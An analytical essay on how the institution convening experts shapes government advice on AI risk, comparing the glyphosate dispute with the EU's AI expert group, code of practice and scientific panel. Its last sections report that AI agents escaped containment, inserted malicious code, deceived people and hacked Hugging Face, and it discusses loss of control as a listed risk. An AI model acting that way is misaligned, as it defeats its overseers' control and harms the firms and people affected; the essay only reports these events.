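# How the Choice of Convening Institution Shapes Government Advice on AI Risk

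## How an institution that convenes experts can shape their advice

Governments have long asked outside scientists for advice on medicines, pesticides and the climate, and they now ask for advice on artificial intelligence too. Usually a ministry, parliament or international body asks an institution to gather a group of experts, who write a report that officials use or ignore when they make policy. This institution, called the convenor, sets up the process, chooses or approves the experts and gives them their question.

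Governments have particular reasons to ask experts about AI, because measurements of its risks are scarce and go out of date quickly. For the same reasons, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method to poll 272 experts in late 2025. In this method, experts rate something anonymously, read one another's reasons and then rate it again. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) points out that much of the data that does exist sits inside companies, which guard it for competitive reasons. An official who wants to know whether next year's models could help someone build a weapon therefore cannot look the answer up, and has to decide whose judgement to rely on.

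The organisers of an expert panel can influence its judgements through the scale they give the experts. The Delphi panel gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. "Catastrophic" meant either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to such definitions could push individual risks across the 10% line. Their scale did not cover harm to AI systems themselves, so experts struggled to rate the risk to AI welfare, and the team left that risk out of its main chart.

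### Who convenes

A national academy is a self-governing society of elected scholars that also advises government, usually through committees. Its standing comes from its members' reputations.

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) credits the first institutes with authority, money and perhaps access to sensitive information that outside groups would not see. It also suggests that being inside government may have lowered the risk of capture, in which a public body comes to serve the interests it oversees, although relations with AI companies remain a difficulty. Being inside government also makes the institutes dependent on ministers, and governments have renamed several of them since 2025.

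Research institutes, whether at universities or independent like the US non-profit RAND, are freer to choose their subjects, but they depend on grants and contracts, so it matters who funds them. A government appoints an ad hoc panel of experts for one task and then dissolves it. The panel has no rules or staff of its own and has to borrow both, often from the office that appointed it.

Real processes mix these types. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), over 30 countries and international organisations nominated representatives to an advisory panel. The secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the staff who ran the daily work, came from the UK's AI Safety Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. People still disagree about who should convene experts. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that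 the field's leading research conference should do it because the international AI summits are too political. He concedes that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry money, but thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage that.

### Five points of influence

A convenor can shape the advice at five points without having to tell any expert what to think.

1. The question. The written task, or mandate, settles what the experts look at. A US National Academies study of AI and biology concentrated on specialised biological design tools and did not examine general-purpose models in depth, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026).
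2. The choice of members. Four of the forty experts on the UN's scientific panel on AI hold their main jobs at large US technology firms, by the count in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.
3. The evidence admitted. The first international report on AI safety relied only on published sources, Pouget and colleagues note, and had no way to take in classified or proprietary data.
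4. The handling of disagreement. The chair of that same report had full editorial control, and Ireland's representative, who found its general tone "excessively negative", published a brief dissent.
5. Publication. Governments approve the summary of each report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body to which writers often compare the UN's AI panel, line by line.

The last two have larger drawbacks than they seem to. Bommasani explains that IPCC authors settle disputes by discussion instead of voting, and that where they cannot agree they use standard phrases tied to stated likelihoods. Line-by-line approval then gives governments a stake in the result. But the cycle takes five to seven years, and participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that the need for consensus had exposed the IPCC to pressure from governments that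 prefer low estimates of risk. They expected a similar body for AI to face the same pressure from AI developers as well as governments.

A member of a group advising a government has a conflict of interest when a job, shares, a grant or some other tie could affect their judgement on the matter at hand. Members state these ties in a declaration of interests. Recusal means stepping aside from a decision in which one has an interest. The convenor decides which ties members must declare, whether the declarations are public, and when members must recuse themselves.

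Without such rules, readers can be badly misled. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examines an article calling for science-based AI policy, with Bommasani as lead author, and reports that five of its seventeen authors had company ties the article did not disclose. It argues that a policymaker who knew of those ties might have read the article very differently. Disclosure tells readers about a tie but does not remove it. Strict recusal can leave a panel without the people who have seen the newest systems, because companies hold much of the best information on the subject. Declarations can cover the organisers' funding as well as the members' financial interests. Saeri and colleagues, for example, state that an Australian bank funded their study and reviewed its design but had no influence on the data or the analysis.

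### Glyphosate: one weedkiller and two answers

The best-known example of two convenors disagreeing concerns glyphosate, the world's most widely used herbicide. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, convened 17 experts from 11 countries for eight days, and they classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer threat to humans.

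A common explanation is that the two bodies answered different questions. A hazard is something that can cause harm, and a risk is the chance that it will, given how much of it people are exposed to. Bleach under the sink is a hazard, and the risk depends on whether anyone drinks it. IARC (2015) describes its finding as a hazard classification, a statement about how strong the evidence is that glyphosate can cause cancer. Australia's pesticide regulator, the APVMA, therefore warns in *What is the IARC?* that IARC's findings are not directly comparable with a regulator's risk assessment.

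This works well for one pair of findings. In 2016 a joint meeting of the WHO and the UN's food agency could not exclude that very high doses of glyphosate cause cancer in mice, but judged a cancer risk to people from their diet unlikely. That does not contradict IARC's finding. Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues give this account in *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (2017). They worked at EFSA and at the German institute that drafted the EU assessment, so they were parties to the dispute.

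It does not work for EFSA. The EU review later covered exposure and safe doses, but it started with hazard and proposed no cancer classification at that stage, so the two bodies gave different answers to the same hazard question.

They did differ over what "glyphosate" meant. Farmers spray glyphosate mixed with other chemicals that help it enter the plant. EFSA assessed glyphosate alone, while IARC grouped it with the products that contain it. According to EFSA's fact sheet *Glyphosate* (2015), this distinction "mainly explains" the gap between their conclusions, because the DNA damage in tests of some mixtures probably came from the other ingredients. IARC rejects this. Its finding of "sufficient" evidence in animals came from studies of pure glyphosate, and it rated the evidence of DNA damage as strong for both the pure substance and the mixtures. IARC's argument is stronger on the animal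 tumours, since other ingredients cannot explain the results of tests that left them out.

IARC and EFSA also did not have the same studies to work from. IARC admits only material in the public domain, so that outside scientists can check its work. EU law requires manufacturers to submit safety studies, and EFSA read the original reports. The difference mattered a great deal for the animal evidence, because almost all the long-term cancer tests of glyphosate come from industry. IARC had access to them through summaries that regulators published in 1993 and 2004. The EU reviewers also accepted as valid two mouse studies and three rat studies that did not appear in those summaries.

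Neither rule is obviously wrong, since EFSA saw more evidence but outsiders could check less of it. *The need for independent research on the health effects of glyphosate-based herbicides* objects that the EU's review groups also included scientists who did not disclose their names or financial interests. The European Parliament later called for pesticide approvals to be based on published, peer-reviewed work by independent scientists.

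Still, the extra studies don't fully explain the disagreement, because the two groups also interpreted shared studies differently. IARC saw significant effects in two rat studies and rising tumour trends in two mouse studies. The EU reviewers judged these findings insignificant, and EFSA considered tumours at high doses unreliable evidence because general poisoning might have caused them. IARC answered that the cancers had appeared without toxicity. When a critic pursued the issue of the rodent tests, de Seze and de Bruijn (2017) replied for EFSA and the EU's chemicals agency that they saw no reason to reopen the evaluations.

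The human evidence allows the clearest comparison because, according to Tarazona and colleagues, EFSA reassessed the same information that IARC had used. Some case-control studies, which compare people who have a cancer with people who do not, linked glyphosate to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. A cohort study, which followed more than 50,000 US farmers and pesticide applicators over time, found no link. IARC thought the follow-up was too short for the cohort study to outweigh the others. It pooled all the results, found an association and called the evidence "limited". EFSA's experts gave the cohort study more weight, and most of them thought the evidence was insufficient for any classification. One scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, attributed the difference to method, saying that EFSA weighed all the evidence together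 while IARC let a single positive study take precedence over negative ones. That explanation is hard to reconcile with IARC's pooled analysis, which included the cohort study.

The distinction between hazard and risk explains little of the 2015 gap. The narrower definition of the substance and the extra industry studies explain some of it. The rest comes from how each group weighed results that were available to both. Because the two systems define "limited" and "sufficient" evidence in similar words, that difference is more a matter of judgement than of rules. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributed, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

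The disagreement over glyphosate also does not show that IARC is generally stricter than the EU. Of 53 pesticides that both systems had assessed by 2017, 29 had equivalent classifications, and where the two differed, the EU was stricter slightly more often. The dispute over glyphosate remains unsettled. Henderson's *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data* reports that in 2026 the EU's chemicals agency considered a new study and maintained its view that glyphosate needs no cancer label. In December, PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026) still presented both sides.

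### What research on scientific advice adds

Scholars had been describing such disputes long before 2015. In *The Fifth Branch*, a 1990 study of US regulation, Jasanoff argued that science advisers had become a fifth branch of government, counting the regulatory agencies as the fourth. Her main claim, which she restates in *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, is that people draw the line between science and policy while they give advice, rather than starting with one already in place.

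In rough outline, she argues that when an agency proposes a rule, its opponents expose every weakness in the underlying studies, and the agency must rebuild a plausible scientific case or the rule loses legitimacy. Scientists, officials and interest groups all compete to say what the science means, partly through the labels they use. Calling a matter "science" gives scientists authority over it, and calling it "policy" returns that authority to officials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has an example in its opening pages, stating that the countries' advisory panel provided "technical feedback only" and that neither the report nor the panel endorses any policy. This wording keeps the experts out of policy decisions, which belong to governments, and also protects their text from being treated as a bargaining position.

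Jasanoff (2005), in *Judgment Under Siege*, goes further and argues that assessments of this kind typically have no single correct outcome on which everyone agrees. This is persuasive for questions such as how much risk a society should bear. It is less so for whether glyphosate causes lymphoma at a given dose, which has a correct answer however long it takes to find. Some questions about AI also have correct answers, and a convenor can get those wrong.

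Roger Pielke Jr., a US political scientist, sorts experts by how they treat a decision-maker's options. His *Making sense of science in policy and politics* summarises this framework, which comes from his book *The Honest Broker*. The pure scientist stays out of the decision, and the science arbiter answers factual questions. The issue advocate tries to narrow the options, often to one, while the honest broker sets them out and may add to them. Pielke criticises the stealth issue advocate, who pushes one policy while claiming only to report the science, but he doesn't object to open advocacy. He thinks single experts can rarely act as arbiters or brokers, because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant, and that committees attached to respected institutions do both jobs best.

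That argument for caring about the convenor assumes that a committee can be neutral. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Pielke himself has accused the IPCC of stealth advocacy. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* favors the political scientist Charles Lindblom's idea that all analysis serves some constituency, so experts should know which one they serve, stay honest with the data and try to help solve the common problem. On that view, it would be better to have several institutions that are open about their loyalties than to look for a neutral one.

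*Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) describes a boundary organisation as one that sits between politics and science and meets three conditions. It produces things that both sides can use for their own purposes, such as a patent, which gives a scientist credit and a politician a measure of output. It involves people from both sides, along with professionals who mediate between them. It is also accountable to each side separately. One candidate is the Health Effects Institute in the US, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry jointly fund to support and review research on air pollution.

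The idea is that an organisation stays stable by answering to two masters who would both object if it leaned too far, which runs against the usual advice to protect experts by isolating them. But the workshop presented its cases as a check on whether the idea was plausible, not as a test of it. One of its own examples, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, had a reputation for political neutrality, yet a new Republican majority abolished it in 1995, mainly to show that it was serious about cutting spending. Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, adds that blurring the line between science and politics can lead scientists to copy the habits of politics and politicians to copy those of science.

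### Three rival explanations

Suppose two expert groups give different advice on AI and different institutions convened them. The convenor may have had nothing to do with it.

The government may have chosen the convenor because it expected a certain answer, in which case the minister's choice shaped the advice more than the institution did. Research on glyphosate is a recent case that raises this suspicion. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. spent years arguing that the chemical is dangerous, and as US health secretary he put large sums into research on it. In November 2026 the National Institutes of Health, part of his department, released three analyses linking glyphosate to cancer. *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Center for Biological Diversity, stressed how sharply the analyses differ from the EPA's position. The blogger Health Nerd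 replied in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (2026) that the documents contain no new data and show little sign of a link. This does not prove that Kennedy's views shaped the analyses, but it shows why one has to ask who picked the institution and what they already believed. If the advice embarrasses the government that asked for it, that is good evidence that the government did not choose the convenor to get a certain answer.

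Experts may also arrive with their minds made up. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts who fell into two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried were also the least familiar with the basic concepts of AI safety. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the organisers recruited 22 forecasters and specialists because they already disagreed about the danger. If people hold views this firmly, a panel's report may only reflect which camp had more members. Because the convenor usually chooses the members, it would still influence the advice, but almost entirely through that choice, and the drafting rules would hardly matter.

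Reports may also disagree because the evidence changed between them. In the glyphosate case, IARC worked from regulators' summaries, parts of which were more than a decade old. AI changes much faster than toxicology, and panels that met before and after the release of a new generation of models were in effect assessing different technology. Two reports a year apart can therefore contradict each other without anyone having pressured either panel.

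All three can be true at once, and comparing a single pair of reports will rarely distinguish them. It helps to compare cases in which one thing stays the same while another changes. The two glyphosate reviews took place over the same period, so the passage of time explains little of their disagreement. But the reviews differed in the scope of the question, the members and the rules on evidence, which is why the argument about them has gone on for a decade. Both groups used the human studies, so comparing only their treatment of those studies also rules out the missing industry data as an explanation and leaves the difference in weighing.

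The same approach works for advice on AI. If a body's conclusions shift after it receives a new mandate, its institutional character cannot be the whole explanation. If two bodies take up nearly the same question within a few months, timing explains less of any difference between their conclusions. If one expert sits on two panels, signing different conclusions weakens the case that the expert's settled views explain the advice, while signing the same conclusions strengthens it.

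These comparisons are much weaker evidence than an experiment, because there are few of them and governments do not assign questions to institutions at random. "The same body" can also be a misleading description, because an institute may keep its name and building while its minister, its budget and half its staff change.

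## The European Commission: from a stakeholder group to a scientific panel set up by law

The European Commission is the EU's executive, which proposes EU laws and enforces many of them. Since 2018 it has turned to outside experts on AI three times, choosing them under different rules each time. The first group included company representatives alongside academics and campaigners. The Commission then put 13 independent experts in charge of drafting a code and let about a thousand other participants comment. For the third body, it had to follow a law that bars anyone who works for an AI company.

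The Commission's expert groups had a poor reputation before it began working on AI. In *Who are the experts?*, a report for the campaign group Transparency International, Freund (2016) wrote that the Commission had 826 such groups and that industry supplied 98% of the experts advising its tax department. The European Parliament froze the Commission's budget over the groups in 2012 and again in 2014.

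### The High-Level Expert Group

In March 2018 the Commission invited applications for a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists it as an informal, temporary group that was to draft ethics guidelines and then make medium- and long-term policy recommendations to feed into EU law-making. About 500 people and organisations applied, and in June the Commission appointed 52 members, 30 men and 22 women. According to VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*, they included people from Google, IBM, BMW and Bayer, as well as Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

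Members left and the Commission replaced them, so the published counts vary. In an answer to the European Parliament, Breton (2022), the commissioner responsible, gave the final membership as 50: 23 from industry, 17 from academia, 6 from civil society and 4 from public bodies. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (EUobserver, 2022) counted 26 business members out of 56, probably because it included people who had already left. Business held 46% of the seats on either count. Access Now, a digital rights group with a member on the panel, complained of a business majority. Business fell short of a majority, but civil society had only six seats.

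Breton defended the group's membership by saying that its two tasks covered research, data protection, law and business as well as ethics, so the Commission needed companies of different sizes from different sectors. This argument is fair for the investment recommendations but weaker for the ethics guidelines, since few members were ethicists. EUobserver also reported, citing internal documents, that the Commission had first planned for more civil society members and fewer companies. The European Trade Union Confederation got a seat only when one of its member unions gave one up.

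Members who sat as individuals had to declare their interests and be free of conflicts, but those who represented a company or an association did not, since everyone knew whom they represented. Breton said that the Commission had scrutinised the declarations, but outsiders could not check this because the Commission refused to release them, saying they contained personal data. EUobserver searched public records instead and linked at least nine of the academics and civil society members to institutions that took money from large technology companies. The Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, for instance, ran a laboratory that Google and Microsoft funded, and the economist Andrea Renda held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe.

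Both denied any conflict. Floridi said he worked with full academic freedom, and Renda said Google had played no part in selecting him and had never interfered. There is no evidence that either changed a position for money. Mohamed Abdalla, a computer scientist who compares technology lobbying with tobacco lobbying, made a better objection, that funding affects who applies. Academics who dislike the technology companies are less likely to seek posts those companies fund, so friendlier views are overrepresented among the people a convenor can pick.

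### Red lines and ethics washing

The group's worst quarrel was over "red lines", meaning uses of AI that the EU should ban outright. The group had asked Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who represented Europe's universities, to lead the work on them. By Metzinger's account in EUobserver, the chair, former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, told him to remove any mention of "non-negotiable" uses, and industry members threatened to quit if the word stayed in. In AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, Ursula Pachl of the European consumers' organisation BEUC blamed Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry association DigitalEurope, for the removal of the term. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. These accounts come mostly from one side of the dispute, but Metzinger and Pachl represented different interests and largely agree.

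The companies could make that threat because the Commission had set up the group so that the guidelines' authority would come from agreement among every kind of stakeholder. Any bloc that could walk out therefore had something close to a veto.

The group also cut a section on long-term risks, in which Metzinger and others had warned that AI systems might one day become so intelligent that they acted independently, or develop consciousness or a morality of their own. Metzinger thought this very unlikely but did not want the EU to ignore it. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who helped with some of the drafting, wrote in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) that none of their joint work had survived. Opposition to the section came from academics as well as industry. The members AlgorithmWatch names as finding it excessive were Floridi and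 the ethicist Virginia Dignum, so a group without any companies might have cut it too.

The group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. They set seven requirements for AI systems:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
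- accountability

None of them was binding, and most concern harms that AI systems of the time were already causing or could cause.

Metzinger attacked the guidelines the same week. In extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and said that they ignored long-term risks. He thought the phrase "trustworthy AI" was conceptual nonsense, since only people can be trustworthy. Yet he also called the text the best in the world on its subject. More broadly, he accused companies of "ethics washing", by which he meant organising ethical debates to look responsible while delaying or avoiding regulation. According to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), he urged universities to take the debate out of industry's hands. Wagner expresses the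 same worry in the title of *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*.

Some of the people Metzinger criticised replied. Bonefeld-Dahl described the group as "very diverse", with members from all kinds of backgrounds. Metzinger had singled out a new AI ethics centre in Munich that Facebook had funded. Its head, Christoph Lütge, said that the centre had no obligations to the company and that "what counts for ethics is the outcome", whatever a company's motives. That is a sensible test for the group too.

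In June 2019 the same members published their policy recommendations. This time they did call for a ban on using AI to score citizens, as well as limits on mass surveillance, according to Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019). Metzinger and another member, Access Now's Fanny Hidvegi, still condemned the report, much of which only recommended further study. Access Now's *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* acknowledged that the recommendations took some steps in the right direction. Veale (2020), in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, found serious gaps in them, including little discussion of the power that comes with owning computing infrastructure.

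When the Commission followed with a policy paper in 2020, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh asked in *Und was ist mit der Ethik?* whether the group's ethicists had been a fig leaf. But in April 2021 the Commission proposed a binding law that used five of the seven requirements, and the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 bans several uses outright, including some kinds of social scoring. If industry had hoped that ethics guidelines would replace regulation in Europe, it failed. The narrower charge that companies weakened the guidelines is more convincing. Stambolieva and Christiaens (2024) reach a similar view in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, arguing from a close reading of the guidelines that "trustworthy AI" was open enough for every party to read its own aims into it, and that industry's aims prevailed.

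Metzinger later softened his criticism. In 2019 he had called the trustworthy AI story a way of developing markets, with ethics as decoration. But he told Forschung & Lehre (2021) that the basic European idea was absolutely right, and explained how ethically reliable technology could give Europe an advantage over the US and China.

### The code of practice

The AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and heavier ones on those whose models pose "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk when training a model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Since the Act gives little detail on how to assess and reduce systemic risk, it provides for a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that follow it can use it to show that they are meeting their legal duties.

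The AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules, organised the drafting. It put out an open call in the summer of 2024 and that September named 13 chairs and vice-chairs, who had to have relevant expertise and no financial interest that could affect their impartiality. They ran four working groups, on transparency and copyright, on identifying systemic risks, on technical ways to reduce those risks, and on how companies should govern themselves. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, chaired the third group and now sits on the scientific panel. Bommasani, who wants NeurIPS to lead on scientific consensus, was one of the vice-chairs.

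More than 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups, could comment on each draft. But the Commission no longer let them write the text, so none of them could block a sentence by threatening to leave.

Companies kept their influence, though, because the Commission needed them to sign the finished code and they could refuse. In a confidential lobbying paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The companies also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that this privileged access let them weaken the text. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI alongside Meta, and notes that the US government opposed the code as well. OpenAI, Anthropic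 and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

The final text came out on 10 July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and four risks are compulsory. Every signatory must assess whether its model could

1. help people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks,
2. escape people's ability to direct, change or shut it down (loss of control),
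3. enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, or
4. manipulate large numbers of people, or people who make high-stakes decisions.

The provider must also set out in advance what level of each risk it would accept, and say who inside the company is responsible. The Commission is still explaining how this should work. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) mostly covers one measure, which requires a provider to assign four jobs: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and checking independently that it is done.

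The third draft, in March 2025, moved large-scale discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights from the compulsory list to one that companies only had to consider. Civil society groups objected, including the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, and Reporters Without Borders left the process because it thought the draft did nothing to protect reliable information. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested to the Commission. The final text restored fundamental rights to the general search for risks that each signatory must make, but not to the compulsory list of four.

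The wording of the Act partly supports the critics. Its definition of systemic risk includes negative effects on fundamental rights, and its preamble gives bias and discrimination as examples. But the definition covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Much weaker systems also discriminate, and other parts of the Act cover AI that companies use to hire people or decide on credit. A drafter could therefore leave discrimination off the list without thinking it unimportant. The omission still gave the providers of the largest models less reason to look for a harm that their models might spread into thousands of other products.

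It is hard to say whether lobbying, the chairs' expertise or this reading of the law shaped the list most. Lobbying does not easily explain why loss of control is on the list, since a company that wanted fewer obligations would be unlikely to ask for it. Zenner (2025), an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, worked on the AI Act negotiations. In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, he says he thinks the vice-chairs' hands-on knowledge and long hours were a large part of why companies adopted the code.

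### A panel with rules in law

Article 68 of the AI Act provides for the scientific panel, and a Commission regulation of March 2025 sets the detailed rules. The panel advises the AI Office and national authorities, mainly on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) set its size at 60 members and their term at two years, which the Commission can renew. Members sit as individuals and cannot send a substitute. They need a doctorate or equivalent experience, and proven expertise in at least one of eight areas, such as model testing, cyberattacks, or measuring the computing power used in training.

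At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of EU countries or of Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, which also belong to the European single market. Each of these countries gets at least one member if it has a suitable candidate, and none can have more than three. Zenner says member states forced these quotas on the Commission, which needed their approval for the regulation. He doubted that a country as small as Malta or Cyprus could always supply someone who knew the most advanced models well. Where candidates were equally qualified, the Commission preferred the underrepresented sex.

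All 27 EU countries have a member on the panel, and 49 of the 60 members come from countries that count towards the four-fifths quota, one more than the minimum. The other eleven are two Americans, two Canadians, two Britons and one person each from China, Egypt, Ukraine, Australia and Switzerland.

The rules on interests are much stricter than in 2018. Applicants may not work for, or have a contract with, any provider of an AI system or general-purpose model, either when they apply or during their term. They must declare their jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts and advisory board seats from the past five years, as well as their current investments. They must also declare research support to their institution, the kind of tie that EUobserver had to uncover itself. The Commission publishes the declarations.

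The form also asks about money from non-profit organisations, which is sensible because much of the funding for research on catastrophic AI risk comes from Coefficient Giving, a large US grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025. A member who thinks loss of control is the most serious danger may work for an institute that depends on such grants. However, the Act's specific test of independence covers only AI providers, so a grant like this does not by itself disqualify anyone.

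The panel has some power of its own. If its members suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it meets the legal conditions for systemic risk, they can adopt a "qualified alert" by simple majority, which must set out the facts and reasons. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the Commission can then demand documents from the provider, test the model and ask for changes, or formally declare that the model poses systemic risk. One third of the members can also back a request for information from a company, but the AI Office decides whether to send it.

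The AI Office also has a lot of influence over the panel in other ways. It provides the secretariat jointly with the Commission's research centre. The secretariat proposes the panel's rules of procedure and must agree to them, manages conflicts of interest, and decides, after consulting the chair, who works on which task. Members get paid only for writing or contributing to work that the AI Office has asked for. Opinions are public unless they would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union", and that last exception is broad enough to cover an inconvenient opinion. The law therefore protects members' independence rather well from companies but less well from the Commission, though a majority of the panel can still issue an alert that the Commission doesn't want.

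### Should ties to industry rule an expert out?

The argument over how strict the panel's rules should be began before applications opened and continued after they closed. In September 2024 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) asked the Commission to exclude everyone with a conflict of interest. Its letter, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academic work to influence regulators indirectly, and that no one can manage conflicts in such a setting. The letter quotes David Michaels, a former head of US workplace safety: "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated."

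The ICCL also made a legal argument, which I think few officials can ignore. The panel's advice can lead to decisions against companies with very good lawyers, who could get those decisions overturned by showing that the panel was not impartial. The ICCL cited a drug company's successful challenge in March 2024. As for talent, it said that the EU and its member states already fund excellent academics, and that if there were too few experts without ties, those with ties could join the Advisory Forum, a separate stakeholder body.

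Zenner argued the other way a year later, because the best people in the field often have some contact with industry through grants, paid testing work or policy projects. He feared a panel of retired generalists, and wanted it to include independent evaluators who had found dangerous capabilities in real models and younger researchers who understood current systems. He thought industry ties were acceptable as long as a decent number of members had none and the group as a whole was impartial.

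The two sides disagree mainly about whether bias is a problem of individuals or of groups. Zenner's view has some merit for alerts, because one compromised member out of 60 can't produce a majority alone. The ICCL's view is stronger for ordinary opinions, because the secretariat may appoint one rapporteur and a few contributors to write the text, and a conflict of interest in one of them would matter a great deal. Strict recusal from particular tasks would address most of the ICCL's concern without losing the expertise that Zenner wants.

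Article 68 is closer to Zenner's position. The text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent potential conflicts of interest", which implies that some will arise. The Commission then excluded experts only for current employment and contracts, and left everything else to disclosure.

The members the Commission chose also fit his description. Most work in universities, and ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, counts ten of its members on the panel. But the list also includes Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded the testing organisation Apollo Research, and two former OpenAI employees, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton. CAIS's *Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026) announced a member from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit that works on catastrophic risk and has received grants from Coefficient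 Giving. Model testers are awkward cases for the contract rule because their organisations often work under agreements with the companies whose models they test.

The members chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. According to the University of Cambridge, five panellists are current or former members of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. One of them, Charlotte Stix, had compiled a survey of the EU's AI policy that described the EU's vision as centred on "ethical AI" (Stix, 2021). Two other panellists, Raja Chatila and Fredrik Heintz, had sat on the 2018 group.

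### The panel's first six months

The Commission appointed the panel and the Advisory Forum on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the office's first formal requests to companies to 24 August.

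The panel soon faced an emergency. Over the summer, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped the environments meant to contain them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, also mentioned agents that inserted malicious code and deceived people. Some agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three other firms.

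On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on these incidents, on whether people can still monitor new models, and on AI that improves itself. Members then helped write the questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the questions covered the cases in which models had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the affair as the first real test of the law.

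The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. It discussed its first work on testing methods and on four groups of risks: cyberattacks; harmful manipulation and "socio-technical" risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control. These match the four risks in the code, except for the addition of socio-technical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI. The Commission's account of the panel's work up to that point does not mention any qualified alerts.

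*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December the Commission was assessing the companies' answers and could open formal investigations within weeks, with fines of up to 3% of annual sales. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three non-profits, two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell urge the Commission to go further, complaining that the strictest duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves.

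### What changed besides the rules

In 2019 the Commission's experts dropped long-term risks and wrote mostly about fairness, privacy and transparency. In 2025 and 2026, loss of control was on the compulsory list and then at the top of the agenda, and it was now fundamental rights campaigners who complained about omissions. Over the same years the Commission went from giving companies seats to excluding their employees. This overlap does not by itself show that companies had kept catastrophic risks out.

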